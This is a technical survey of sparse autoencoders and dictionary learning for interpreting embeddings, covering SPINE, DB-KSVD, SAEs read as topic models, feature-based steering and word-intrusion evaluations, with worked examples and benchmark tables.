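In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues had already trained an SAE on GloVe and word2vec vectors. They used 15,000 words to train their method, SPINE, and 2,000 to choose its settings. SPINE turned each 300-dimensional vector into 1,000 activations.

SPINE's encoder is a linear layer followed by a capped ReLU, which also replaces values above one with one. During training, the program adds random noise to the word vectors, which made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error. The loss has three terms:

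1. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error.
2. The average sparsity loss is Σⱼ max(0, ρⱼ − 0.15)², where ρⱼ is the average activation of feature j over all words. It penalises features that are active too much of the time.
3. The partial sparsity loss is the average over words of Σⱼ xⱼ(1 − xⱼ). Each term is zero when xⱼ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5.

The third term, the partial sparsity loss, is needed because the second term constrains only a feature's average activation. Over four words, activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5, and so do four activations of 0.5, but only the first set is sparse. Adding this loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at comparable reconstruction error.

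Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty that later SAEs adopted, but it produced less coherent features at a given reconstruction error. One reason they give is that the L1 penalty does not depend on how activity is distributed over the features. If one feature is on for every word and another for none, the penalty is the same as if each were on for half the words.

SPINE's codes are only loosely sparse. With 1,000 features and a target average activation of 0.15, a typical word's activations can add up to 150.

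SPINE also provides an early comparison of a trained encoder with a solver, and the encoder had no overall advantage on the seven tasks tested. SPINE scored higher than the rerun of Faruqui and colleagues' solver-based method on four of the tasks with GloVe embeddings and on two with word2vec.

### The SAEs of 2022 and 2023

SAEs became a common tool for transformers after *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to one by Sharkey and colleagues, who published an interim report in 2022. According to Bricken and colleagues, the interim reports on this approach responded to *Toy Models* and led to a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

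Some of this literature makes the connection with word embeddings explicit. Bricken and colleagues cite Mikolov and colleagues' vector arithmetic as evidence that directions can have meanings, and acknowledge that their decomposition is an ordinary matrix factorisation, as used in dictionary learning. In a table of earlier work, Klindt and colleagues group the word-vector studies by Murphy, Faruqui, Subramanian, Arora and their colleagues with Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary and Bricken and colleagues' SAE.

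Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations and analysed one with 4,096 in detail. More training data made the features subjectively sharper. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset their encoder weights to match embeddings that the SAE reconstructed badly.

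### Why not use a stronger solver?

Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic dictionary learning methods and had significant trouble with overfitting. One reason they chose an SAE instead is that it can be trained on billions of embeddings, which they consider necessary for finding the features of a model trained on a large and varied corpus.

Their second reason is that iterative methods may be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. Exact sparse encoding is NP-hard, and the network certainly doesn't solve an NP-hard problem when it reads its own activations. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

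*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the choice of reading method could matter. If a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, a nonlinear solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical transformer has around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but not for the linear readout.

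If the later layers can't extract a feature, it can't affect the output, so an explanation of the model's behaviour should leave it out. This argument is most convincing for the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. A deep network can process the same information in several layers. Because ISTA also consists of repeated matrix multiplications and thresholds, the network could in principle carry out part of ISTA's search, and a single-layer encoder may be too weak a model of what the network can extract.

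### How DB-KSVD scales up K-SVD

Valentin and colleagues tested the argument about scale by adapting K-SVD, which updates one atom at a time. Their version, Double-Batch KSVD (DB-KSVD), makes four main changes:

1. **Stored inner products.** Matching pursuit needs the inner products of the residual with every atom. DB-KSVD calculates DᵀY and DᵀD once for each encoding step. After picking atom j, it updates the inner products with Dᵀr ← Dᵀr − (r · dⱼ)Dᵀdⱼ. In the three-atom example, they start at (2.2, 1.6, 2.6). Picking d₃ subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 1) and leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0), with no need to calculate the residual itself.
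2. **Parallel atom updates.** K-SVD updates each atom using the latest versions of all the others. DB-KSVD updates a group of atoms at once, one per processor thread, and shares the results before starting the next group. This changes the algorithm, but Valentin and colleagues found that it hardly slowed convergence.
3. **A smaller decomposition.** The update needs only the first singular vector of the matrix Rⱼ, the part of the data that atom j must explain. DB-KSVD gets it from RⱼRⱼᵀ, a d × d matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of embeddings.
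4. **Batches of embeddings.** Each iteration uses a new batch of 65,536 embeddings instead of the whole dataset.

The table gives the time for one iteration on 2,304-dimensional embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Valentin and colleagues extrapolated the times for ordinary K-SVD from a smaller problem.

| Atoms | k | DB-KSVD | Ordinary K-SVD, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 5.5 seconds | 18 hours |
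| 4,096 | 40 | 10.9 seconds | 28 hours |
| 4,096 | 80 | 5.6 minutes | 44 hours |
| 16,384 | 20 | 17.1 seconds | 21 hours |
| 16,384 | 40 | 21.5 seconds | 36 hours |
| 16,384 | 80 | 42.0 seconds | 72 hours |

A complete run with 4,096 atoms and k = 20 took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for ordinary K-SVD. With the same number of atoms and k = 80, 40 iterations would take nearly four hours, because each atom appears in more codes, which makes its matrix Rⱼ wider.

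These runs used 2.6 million embeddings, about 1/3,000 as many as Bricken and colleagues used. Valentin and colleagues saw no improvement in reconstruction with more data, but they cite a theoretical minimum number of samples, which grows with the square of the number of atoms. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 atoms would raise that minimum about 1,000-fold. The DB-KSVD results show that a classic algorithm can handle millions of embeddings, but they don't yet show that it can replace SAEs at the largest dictionary sizes.

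### Results on SAEBench

Valentin and colleagues compared their dictionaries with published SAEs on six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs trained on language models. They also tried a "Matryoshka" version, which divides the atoms into groups of increasing size. Each group gets an equal share of the k non-zero coefficients and fits whatever the earlier groups left unexplained. The table summarises the results for Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms.

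| Test | What it measures | DB-KSVD compared with a standard ReLU SAE | Effect of Matryoshka groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed embeddings | Better | Slightly worse |
| Autointerpretability | How well a short description fits a feature | Not better | Better |
| Absorption | Whether distinct but correlated concepts have separate features | Better | Better |
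| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict known concepts | Better, with one exception | None reported |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | Better | Slightly worse |
| RAVEL | Whether different attributes of the same thing have separate features | Better | None reported |

DB-KSVD was generally competitive with newer kinds of SAE except on autointerpretability. With 16,384 atoms, it did much better than almost all the SAEs on absorption, but the Matryoshka groups no longer clearly improved autointerpretability. Results for the smaller language model Pythia-160M showed similar trends, although there were no SAE scores for comparison on RAVEL.

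Valentin and colleagues suspect that the weak autointerpretability comes from high mutual coherence, since DB-KSVD produced many nearly parallel atoms. Negative coefficients may also contribute, because an atom whose coefficients take both signs is harder to describe in one phrase. In a separate test on images, about half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative.

That test used DINOv2, a vision model, and 1.3 million ImageNet images. Valentin and colleagues encoded the images with matching pursuit for both methods, so any difference in scores comes from the dictionaries. Each cell lists the SAE's score first, and k is 32.

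| Model | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.723 / 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.797 / 0.802 |

DB-KSVD also led on reconstruction and autointerpretability at k = 16 and k = 64, and the SAE led on probing. The SAE's probing advantage almost disappears when the classifier can use five features per class instead of one. For DINOv2-B at k = 32, it falls from 0.039 to 0.003. The SAE seems better at representing a whole class of images with a single feature, while DB-KSVD spreads the same information over several.

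Because two very different methods score about equally well, Valentin and colleagues suggest that both may be close to the theoretical limit. Similar scores alone can't establish this, because both methods assume that embeddings are sparse sums and could fail in the same way if that assumption is wrong. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the model can read the features that matching pursuit finds, which was Bricken and colleagues' second concern.

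### More expressive encoders

O'Neill and colleagues separated the choice of encoder from the choice of dictionary. Their basic synthetic test mixed 3 of 16 known atoms in an 8-dimensional space. They compared an SAE, an encoder with extra layers, ordinary sparse coding and inference-time optimisation. The more sophisticated methods recovered the true codes much more accurately for little extra computation. On GPT-2 embeddings, the encoder with extra layers also gave more interpretable features than an SAE.

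Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used an encoder with five steps. It follows a design that Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, which turns ISTA into a trainable network. ISTA's gradient step can be rewritten as

v = (I − DᵀD/L)x + Dᵀy/L.

If ISTA starts from x = 0, the first term vanishes, and with non-negative codes the first step is exactly an SAE encoder with weights Dᵀ/L and bias −λ/L. Later steps also multiply the current code by the matrix I − DᵀD/L, through which overlapping atoms reduce one another's activations. In the three-atom example, where L is 2, the entry linking d₂ and d₃ is −0.8/2 = −0.4, so an activation of 1.4 for d₃ lowers the next value for d₂ by 0.56, a correction that a one-step encoder lacks. Nelson and colleagues learned the matrix during training and replaced the soft threshold with a rule that keeps the k values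 furthest from zero.

On one synthetic dataset, the five-step encoder reduced the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On real embeddings the error fell much less, from 0.179 to 0.148 for Pythia-160M and from 0.237 to 0.191 for DINOv2. Better reconstruction did not reliably make the features more useful. For Pythia, the language model's prediction loss fell from 4.003 to 3.906, but sparse probing results barely changed, and the score for removing spurious correlations dropped from 0.348 to 0.293. Repeated training runs also agreed less with one another.

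### Errors in the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. They tested SAEs on new combinations of known concepts. For example, the training data might combine concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data combine 1 with 3. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary but not with the SAE's, because many of the SAE's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Dictionary learning with FISTA found better atoms in small problems, but it also failed when there were many concepts.

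A poor encoder can still be part of the cause, because training uses its codes to update the dictionary. For the earlier vector (1.8, 2.4), the SAE's code (0.2, 0.8, 1.4) leaves a residual of (0.76, 0.48). A gradient step with η = 0.1 moves d₃ by 0.1 × 1.4 times this residual and, after rescaling, changes it from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.63, 0.78). The atom was already aligned with the vector, so the update made it worse. With the correct code, any residual would be parallel to d₃ and would not change its direction. Replacing the encoder with a solver after training can't undo such changes.

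These results are compatible with DB-KSVD's similar scores on real models. Researchers can check a dictionary against the true atoms in a synthetic test, but nobody knows the true atoms for Gemma-2-2B or DINOv2, so two dictionaries can score equally well on a benchmark even if both are inaccurate.

### SAEs in use

Some SAEs are far larger than those in these comparisons. According to O'Neill and colleagues, by late 2024 researchers had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 and published SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

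Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs as widely used for vision, language and other kinds of data, and the top-k rule as the most popular way to make codes sparse. Researchers interpret the features as a list of the concepts present in an embedding, and amplify or suppress individual features to steer a model's output. Others use SAEs to oversee models or study scientific data.

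## Sparse autoencoders read as topic models

An SAE's activations are non-negative, so dividing them by their sum gives something that looks like a topic mixture. Girrbach and Akata argue that minimising the SAE loss with an L1 penalty amounts to inferring topics in an LDA-like model of embeddings. They conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that this is why features often work less well than hoped for steering a model.

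### The continuous topic model

In LDA, a document is a sum of words, each drawn from one topic. Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model replaces the words with small vectors. It generates the embedding y of a document or an image as follows:

1. Draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α.
2. Draw the number of contributions N from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
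3. For each contribution, draw a topic using the weights in θ, a direction from a Gaussian centred on that topic's mean direction, and a strength from a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add Gaussian noise.

Suppose the finance direction is (1, 0) and the river direction is (0, 1). Finance contributions of 0.5 and 0.3 and a river contribution of 0.4 add up to the embedding (0.8, 0.4), plus noise. Gaussian LDA would assign this vector to one topic, but here both topics contribute. The strengths are necessary because a mixture of fixed directions could not produce every point in the space.

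### From many small contributions to the L1 loss

The derivation finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the values of the hidden variables with the highest probability density given the embedding. It assumes that every contribution points exactly along its topic's mean direction dₖ. It also assumes that the topics' total strengths are independent and follow a Gamma distribution with shape r and rate λ, so each has mean r/λ.

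1. Topic k receives Nₖ contributions, where Nₖ has a Poisson distribution with mean ρθₖ.
2. Adding n independent Gamma variables of shape r gives a Gamma variable of shape nr. The topic's total strength Sₖ therefore has shape Nₖr.
3. Now let the contributions become more numerous and weaker, so that ρ goes to infinity, r goes to zero and ρr approaches a constant κ. The shape Nₖr settles at κθₖ. With ρ = 1,000, r = 0.01 and θₖ = 0.3, for example, there are about 300 contributions, give or take 17, and the shape is 3, give or take 0.17.
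4. The total strength over all topics, s, then has a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate λ. The topics' shares of it, Sₖ/s, have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθₖ, and are independent of s.
5. When κ is large, the shares stay close to θ, so Girrbach and Akata replace them with θ itself. The embedding becomes y = sDθ + noise, where the columns of D are the topic directions.
6. Define the code as x = sθ. It is non-negative and sums to s, and y = Dx + noise is the SAE's decoder.

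By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior density of s and θ is, up to a constant,

‖y − Dx‖² / (2σ²) + λs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ.

Setting κ = 1 and every αₖ = 1 removes both logarithmic terms. Since s is the sum of the code's entries, what remains is

‖y − Dx‖² / (2σ²) + λ Σₖ xₖ,

the SAE loss with an L1 penalty.

In the three-atom example from the earlier sections, ISTA with a penalty of 0.2 encoded (2.2, 1.6) as (0.875, 0, 1.875). Read as a topic model, this code has a total strength of 2.75 and a topic mixture of (0.32, 0, 0.68). The coefficients that generated the vector, (1, 0, 2), have a total strength of 3 and a mixture of (0.33, 0, 0.67). Here the penalty distorts the total more than the mixture.

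### Checking the derivation

Girrbach and Akata do not raise the difficulties below, which come from an independent check of the algebra.

Step 5 needs a large κ, but the L1 loss appears only at κ = 1. In a document that uses two topics equally, each topic's share of the strength has a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5 when κ = 100. When κ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.35, and one topic supplies more than 90% of the strength in 41% of such documents, so replacing the shares with θ is a poor approximation. Keeping κ at 100 leaves the term −99 log s in the loss, which pushes the total strength towards 99/λ instead of pulling the code towards zero. Starting directly from y = sDθ + noise, with an exponential distribution for s, avoids step 5, but the derivation then no longer uses the word-like contributions that made the model resemble LDA.

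The result also depends on the choice of variables, because a MAP estimate is the peak of a density, and a density changes with the coordinates. With two topics, the codes with total strength s form a line segment whose length is proportional to s, so a smaller s concentrates the same probability on a shorter segment. For K topics, changing from s and θ to the code x adds (K − 1) log s to the loss. This term decreases without bound as s approaches zero. At κ = 1, the most probable code for every embedding would then be zero.

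Setting κ equal to K repairs this, because the two logarithms cancel. It also gives each coefficient an independent exponential distribution, which is the standard Bayesian reading of an L1 penalty on non-negative codes. But the result is an odd topic model, because it makes all mixtures of topics equally likely, while LDA users generally want documents with a few prominent topics. With 3,072 topics, the number of features in Girrbach and Akata's SAEs for comparing topic models, the largest topic in a document has an average weight of only 0.28%. Step 5 also remains inaccurate, since a typical topic's strength then varies by about as much as its average.

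The derivation doesn't involve an encoder. The same loss, up to constant factors, is the objective for Zhang and colleagues' word factors and Yun and colleagues' transformer factors, so those dictionaries are topic models in the same sense. FISTA would come closer to the MAP estimate than an SAE's encoder does. The result is therefore about non-negative sparse coding, which resembles LDA more in its additive form than in its particular probabilities.

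### SAEs with a fixed number of active features

For top-k SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, Girrbach and Akata assume few contributions instead of many. A topic with a mean of ρθₖ contributions receives none with probability exp(−ρθₖ), which is 0.37 when the mean is one. So this model can produce codes with exact zeros, unlike the model behind the L1 loss.

Finding the exact MAP estimate would require searching over sets of active topics. The top-k rule avoids this search by fixing the number of active features and letting the encoder choose them. Girrbach and Akata describe this as an approximation to MAP inference but give no bound on its error. The two kinds of SAE correspond to opposite limits of the continuous topic model.

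### How SAE-TM turns features into topics

Users of topic models expect a manageable number of word lists. Girrbach and Akata's SAE-TM produces them by adding two steps to a trained SAE without changing its weights.

The program first learns a word distribution for each feature. With θₖ now denoting a feature's share of the document's total activation, the probability of word w in the document is

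p(w) = 0.3 p₀(w) + 0.7 Σₖ θₖBₖw,

where p₀ is the word's overall frequency and Bₖw is its probability under feature k. Training adjusts B to make the documents' words probable, with more weight on words that occur in few documents. Apart from the background term p₀, this is LDA's formula with the topic mixtures already known. The background term keeps common words from dominating every feature. For images, a captioning model supplies the words.

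The program then merges features into the desired number of topics. It represents each feature by the average embedding of the most probable words that together cover 90% of its probability. K-means groups these averages, giving frequent features more weight. A merged topic's word distribution is the weighted average of its features' distributions. For example, if features with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 give the word "goal" probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04, the merged probability is 0.07. Changing the number of topics requires rerunning the clustering but not retraining the SAE.

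### SAE-TM against neural topic models

Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. They trained a separate L1 SAE on each dataset. To evaluate the topics, they gave the language model Phi-4 a word-intrusion test, which involves picking out the word that doesn't belong to a topic. Each trial had six words, so random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. They also had Phi-4 rate how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together, from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

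| Topics | Intruder accuracy, SAE-TM | Next best | Rating, SAE-TM | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% (TSCTM) | 77.3 | 70.2 (CombinedTM) |
| 100 | 51.5% | 38.5% (CombinedTM) | 78.0 | 69.0 (AVITM) |
| 200 | 46.6% | 37.6% (CombinedTM) | 75.7 | 68.2 (AVITM) |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% (CombinedTM) | 71.2 | 59.6 (AVITM) |

SAE-TM also came second to TSCTM in topic diversity. On three image datasets it again had the highest average coherence, but with 50 topics its lead over CombinedTM in intruder accuracy was only 42.6% to 42.3%.

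The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. With 500 topics, CombinedTM beat SAE-TM on newsgroup posts (43.5% to 36.8%) and restaurant reviews (43.3% to 37.9%), but scored only 16.9% on film reviews and 17.1% on tweets, about the same as guessing. SAE-TM never dropped to the level of guessing, so its advantage is partly reliability.

The choice of baselines also limits the comparison. It leaves out classical LDA and BERTopic, the latter of which Girrbach and Akata consider incomparable because it assigns each document at most one topic. Only two of the baselines, CombinedTM and FASTopic, use document embeddings, so the embeddings may explain part of SAE-TM's lead over the other six. SAE-TM also merges features by the similarity of their words, which probably raises its coherence.

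A further test measured how well the topics fit the documents. Phi-4 received one active and one inactive topic for each document and judged the relevance of each. SAE-TM's accuracy averaged 66.5%, against 61.7% for the best baseline and 50% for chance. But Phi-4 judged only 38.3% of SAE-TM's active topics relevant. Girrbach and Akata explain that active topics are often broad and hard to match to a document. They also acknowledge that a feature's activation doesn't always reflect the importance of its topic, and that embeddings encode style, sentiment and length as well as themes.

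They present SAE-TM as confirmation of their theory. Coherent topics can show that the method is useful, but not that embeddings follow the continuous topic model, because SAE-TM adds the merging and the word distributions to that model.

### Themes in image collections

This approach is appealing in practice because one SAE can serve many collections. Girrbach and Akata trained a top-k SAE on embeddings of 360 million images, then used it to compare four popular image datasets, which together contain more than 30 million images. ImageNet had more plants and animals and fewer scenes of human interaction than the three datasets collected from the web. CC12M stood out for images containing text.

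They also traced themes in 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined, while landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. The image embeddings represented complex themes in art poorly, so they embedded machine-written captions of the prints instead. The trends depend on what those captions mention.

### SAE features in place of words

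In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) ran existing topic models on the output of an SAE, with features in place of words, rather than reading the SAE itself as a topic model. They call the results Mechanistic Topic Models.

A topic model needs counts, but an SAE feature has a real-valued activation at every token. Zheng and colleagues count a feature each time its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations. If that threshold is 4 and the activations in a five-token text are 0, 5, 3, 6 and 0, the count is 2. They took the features from a published SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 10 of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They used another language model to remove features that seemed spurious or merely grammatical.

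They adapted three topic models to these counts:

- **Mechanistic LDA (mLDA)** treats each counted activation as a word, so a topic is a probability distribution over features.
- **Mechanistic ETM (mETM)** represents a topic by a vector in the language model's activation space and uses the SAE's encoder weights to calculate how likely each feature is to be active on a token. It draws each feature's count separately, since a feature can be active at most once per token, though many features can be active on the same token.
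- **Mechanistic BERTopic (mBERTopic)** builds a document embedding by adding up the features' atoms, weighted by their counts, and clusters the documents as BERTopic does.

The program describes a topic by listing the published descriptions of its top features, or by asking a language model to summarise them in a sentence. Both LDA and mLDA found a religious topic in Phillis Wheatley's poem about being brought from Africa to America. LDA's other main topics were broad poetic themes, while mLDA's concerned race and cultural identity, and history and civic life.

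### Which topics describe a document better?

Word lists and feature descriptions have different vocabularies, so the usual coherence scores aren't a fair way to compare them. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document and the main topics each of two models had assigned to it, then asked which set captured the document better. They made 2,800 such comparisons on each of eight datasets and converted the results to Elo scores. They did this both with topics shown as lists of top words or features and with topics shown as one-sentence summaries.

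A Mechanistic Topic Model had the highest score in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and format. The three variants beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. The advantage was largest for short Reddit comments, poems and creative writing, where it averaged 195 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 75%. For summaries of US congressional bills, the judge preferred word lists to lists of feature descriptions, presumably because the words were more specific. A study with 68 human participants on two of the datasets produced similar rankings.

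Results on ordinary coherence tests were mixed. GPT-4.1 found the intruder in 73% of mLDA's trials and 55% of LDA's for poems. For news articles, it rated LDA's topics as more coherent than mLDA's (2.83 versus 2.71 on a scale from 1 to 3).

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether mLDA finds the same topics as LDA by correlating the topics' weights across documents. On the congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of mLDA's topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic. On the Reddit comments and poems, hardly any did. They take these low correlations as evidence of new topics, but the correlations show only that the two models divide the documents differently.

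The method requires a language model with a suitable SAE, and the quality of its topics depends on the chosen layer and the accuracy of the feature descriptions.

### Steering text towards a topic

Because each topic consists of SAE features, it defines a direction in the language model's activation space. To compute this direction, Zheng and colleagues add up the features' atoms, weighted by their importance in the topic, and rescale the sum to length one. As the model generates text, they set each hidden state's component along this direction to a chosen strength.

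For each topic, a language model received equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts and picked the one that best fitted the topic's description. With mLDA, it picked a steered text in 84% to 99% of trials, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The test is lenient because the steered texts covered several steering strengths, and a trial succeeded if any one of them fitted the description better than every unsteered text.

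Steering strengths of 30 to 50 accounted for 80% of the wins but also made the text less natural. Perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under the original model, was about 6.2 without steering, 7.5 to 8.9 at a strength of 30, and 11.0 to 20.1 at 50. Zheng and colleagues describe these values as close to the baseline, which is fair for the weaker settings but not for the strongest.

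Another experiment measured how much steering raised the probability of documents about the topic relative to other documents. A direction built from all the topic's features had a larger effect than one built from only the top 1, 5 or 10. This supports the view that a theme is spread over many features, and it also shows that a theme can be used for steering.

### Are features themes or controls?

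Girrbach and Akata's model doesn't imply that features make poor controls. If y = Dx + noise, adding more of atom k to an embedding makes it resemble the embedding of a document with more of topic k. Whether a language model then writes about that topic depends on how its later layers use the embedding, which the continuous topic model doesn't describe. Their experiments don't test this either, because they analysed embeddings without generating text from them.

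The evidence against features as controls comes mainly from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested features from published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers of each model. For each layer, *AxBench* took 500 concepts from descriptions of the SAE's features and compared methods on two tasks. The first, detection, is recognising texts that contain the concept. Its score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The second, steering, is making the model mention the concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each response 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

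| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. The difference of means, which Shafran and colleagues also used as a baseline, compares the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates.

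SAE features did badly on both tasks. On detection they scored 0.695, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.914. Much of that gap seems to come from inaccurate descriptions, since choosing a feature with labelled examples raised the score to 0.917. The best feature still scored below a linear probe. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions tend to concern individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Girrbach and Akata also cite a 2025 blog post by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, as evidence that SAEs are inferior to linear probes.

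The linear probe's results are a problem for Girrbach and Akata's explanation. A probe is trained to recognise one specific concept, so it isn't a theme that combines with others, yet it steered worse than the SAE features. Better feature selection also improved detection without improving steering. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept can evidently be poor for producing it, however the direction was found.

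Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they looked for a tag whose posts often activated it, while posts without the tag mostly did not. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs from each forum. To steer the model, they fixed the feature's activation at a chosen value.

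With tags from several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Wu and colleagues had also tuned the steering strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen mention individual tuning as a difference. The choice of features seems to matter more, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions.

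This shows that some features steer the model well, but not that a typical feature does. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the features on simpler, more popular ones. Prompting also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

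Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern tasks in which the user already knows the concept, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts. For example, a researcher might look for unexpected features of medical records that predict a patient's health, or for unknown biases in a model. The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the AxBench results better than the one between themes and controls, because a user who can name a concept can write a prompt or collect examples of it, and SAE training uses neither.

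Mechanistic Topic Models offer some support for this position, because topic modelling searches for unknown concepts. The relevant comparison is with other methods that find themes without labels. mLDA scored higher than BERTopic, one such method, in all 16 combinations of dataset and format that Zheng and colleagues tested.

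## Testing whether people can tell what a component means

Researchers themselves named most of the components in the earlier sections after reading each component's top words or passages. People can find a theme in almost any list, so a name that seems to fit is weak evidence that the component has a clear meaning. The word-intrusion test gives stronger evidence because each question has a right answer that the judge doesn't know.

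### The original test on topic models

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed the test for topic models. For each question, a program takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic. The intruder has high probability in another topic, so that judges don't spot it just because it is rare. The judge sees the six words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". A judge who guesses at random is right one time in six. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of judges who find the intruder.

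A companion test, topic intrusion, checks the topic mixtures. The judge reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics as lists of eight words. Three are the document's main topics, and the judge must find the fourth, which has a low weight. The score is the average over judges of

log θ(true intruder) − log θ(chosen topic),

where θ is the weight of a topic in the document. It is zero when every judge is right. If the true intruder has a weight of 0.01 and two of eight judges instead choose a topic with a weight of 0.2, each of those two contributes −3.0 and the score is −0.75.

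Chang and colleagues fitted models with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They compared LDA with an older model, pLSI, which has no Dirichlet distribution over topic mixtures, and with the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Eight paid online workers answered each question. The researchers removed proper nouns because judges in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. The score therefore depends on what the judges know, so a specialised topic can fail with one group and pass with another.

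### Better predictions, less readable topics

Before this study, researchers had mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it was not trained on. CTM usually did best on this measure. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log probability per word was −7.387, compared with −7.427 for LDA and −7.436 for pLSI. But the judges found the intruder least often in CTM's topics, and models with higher likelihood tended to have lower precision. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained.

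The result doesn't prove that CTM's topics are less coherent. Chang and colleagues point out that CTM finds correlated topics, so the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one shown. A word about sculpture is hard to spot among words about painting, even if both topics are clear. The test measures how distinct a topic is from the others as well as how well its own words belong together.

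One odd word can also lower the score of an otherwise clear topic. The top words of one LDA topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder. Polysemy seems to make the test harder too, since precision was somewhat lower when the displayed words had more senses in WordNet (rank correlation −0.235).

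### Human scores for word vectors

Murphy et al. applied the test to word vectors in 2012, with coordinates in place of topics. In later versions, the judge sees the four highest-ranked words on a coordinate and one intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. chose intruders that ranked in the bottom half on that coordinate and in the top tenth on another. Templeton required only that the intruder rank in the bottom half. In all the experiments below, three judges answered each question.

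| Experiment | Coordinates tested | Dense vectors | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets of vectors | The 25 with the highest variance in each set | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 300, random for sparse codes | 23.0% | Faruqui's method 28.2%, SPINE 68.4% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 300, random for sparse codes | 26.1% | Faruqui's method 41.8%, SPINE 74.8% |
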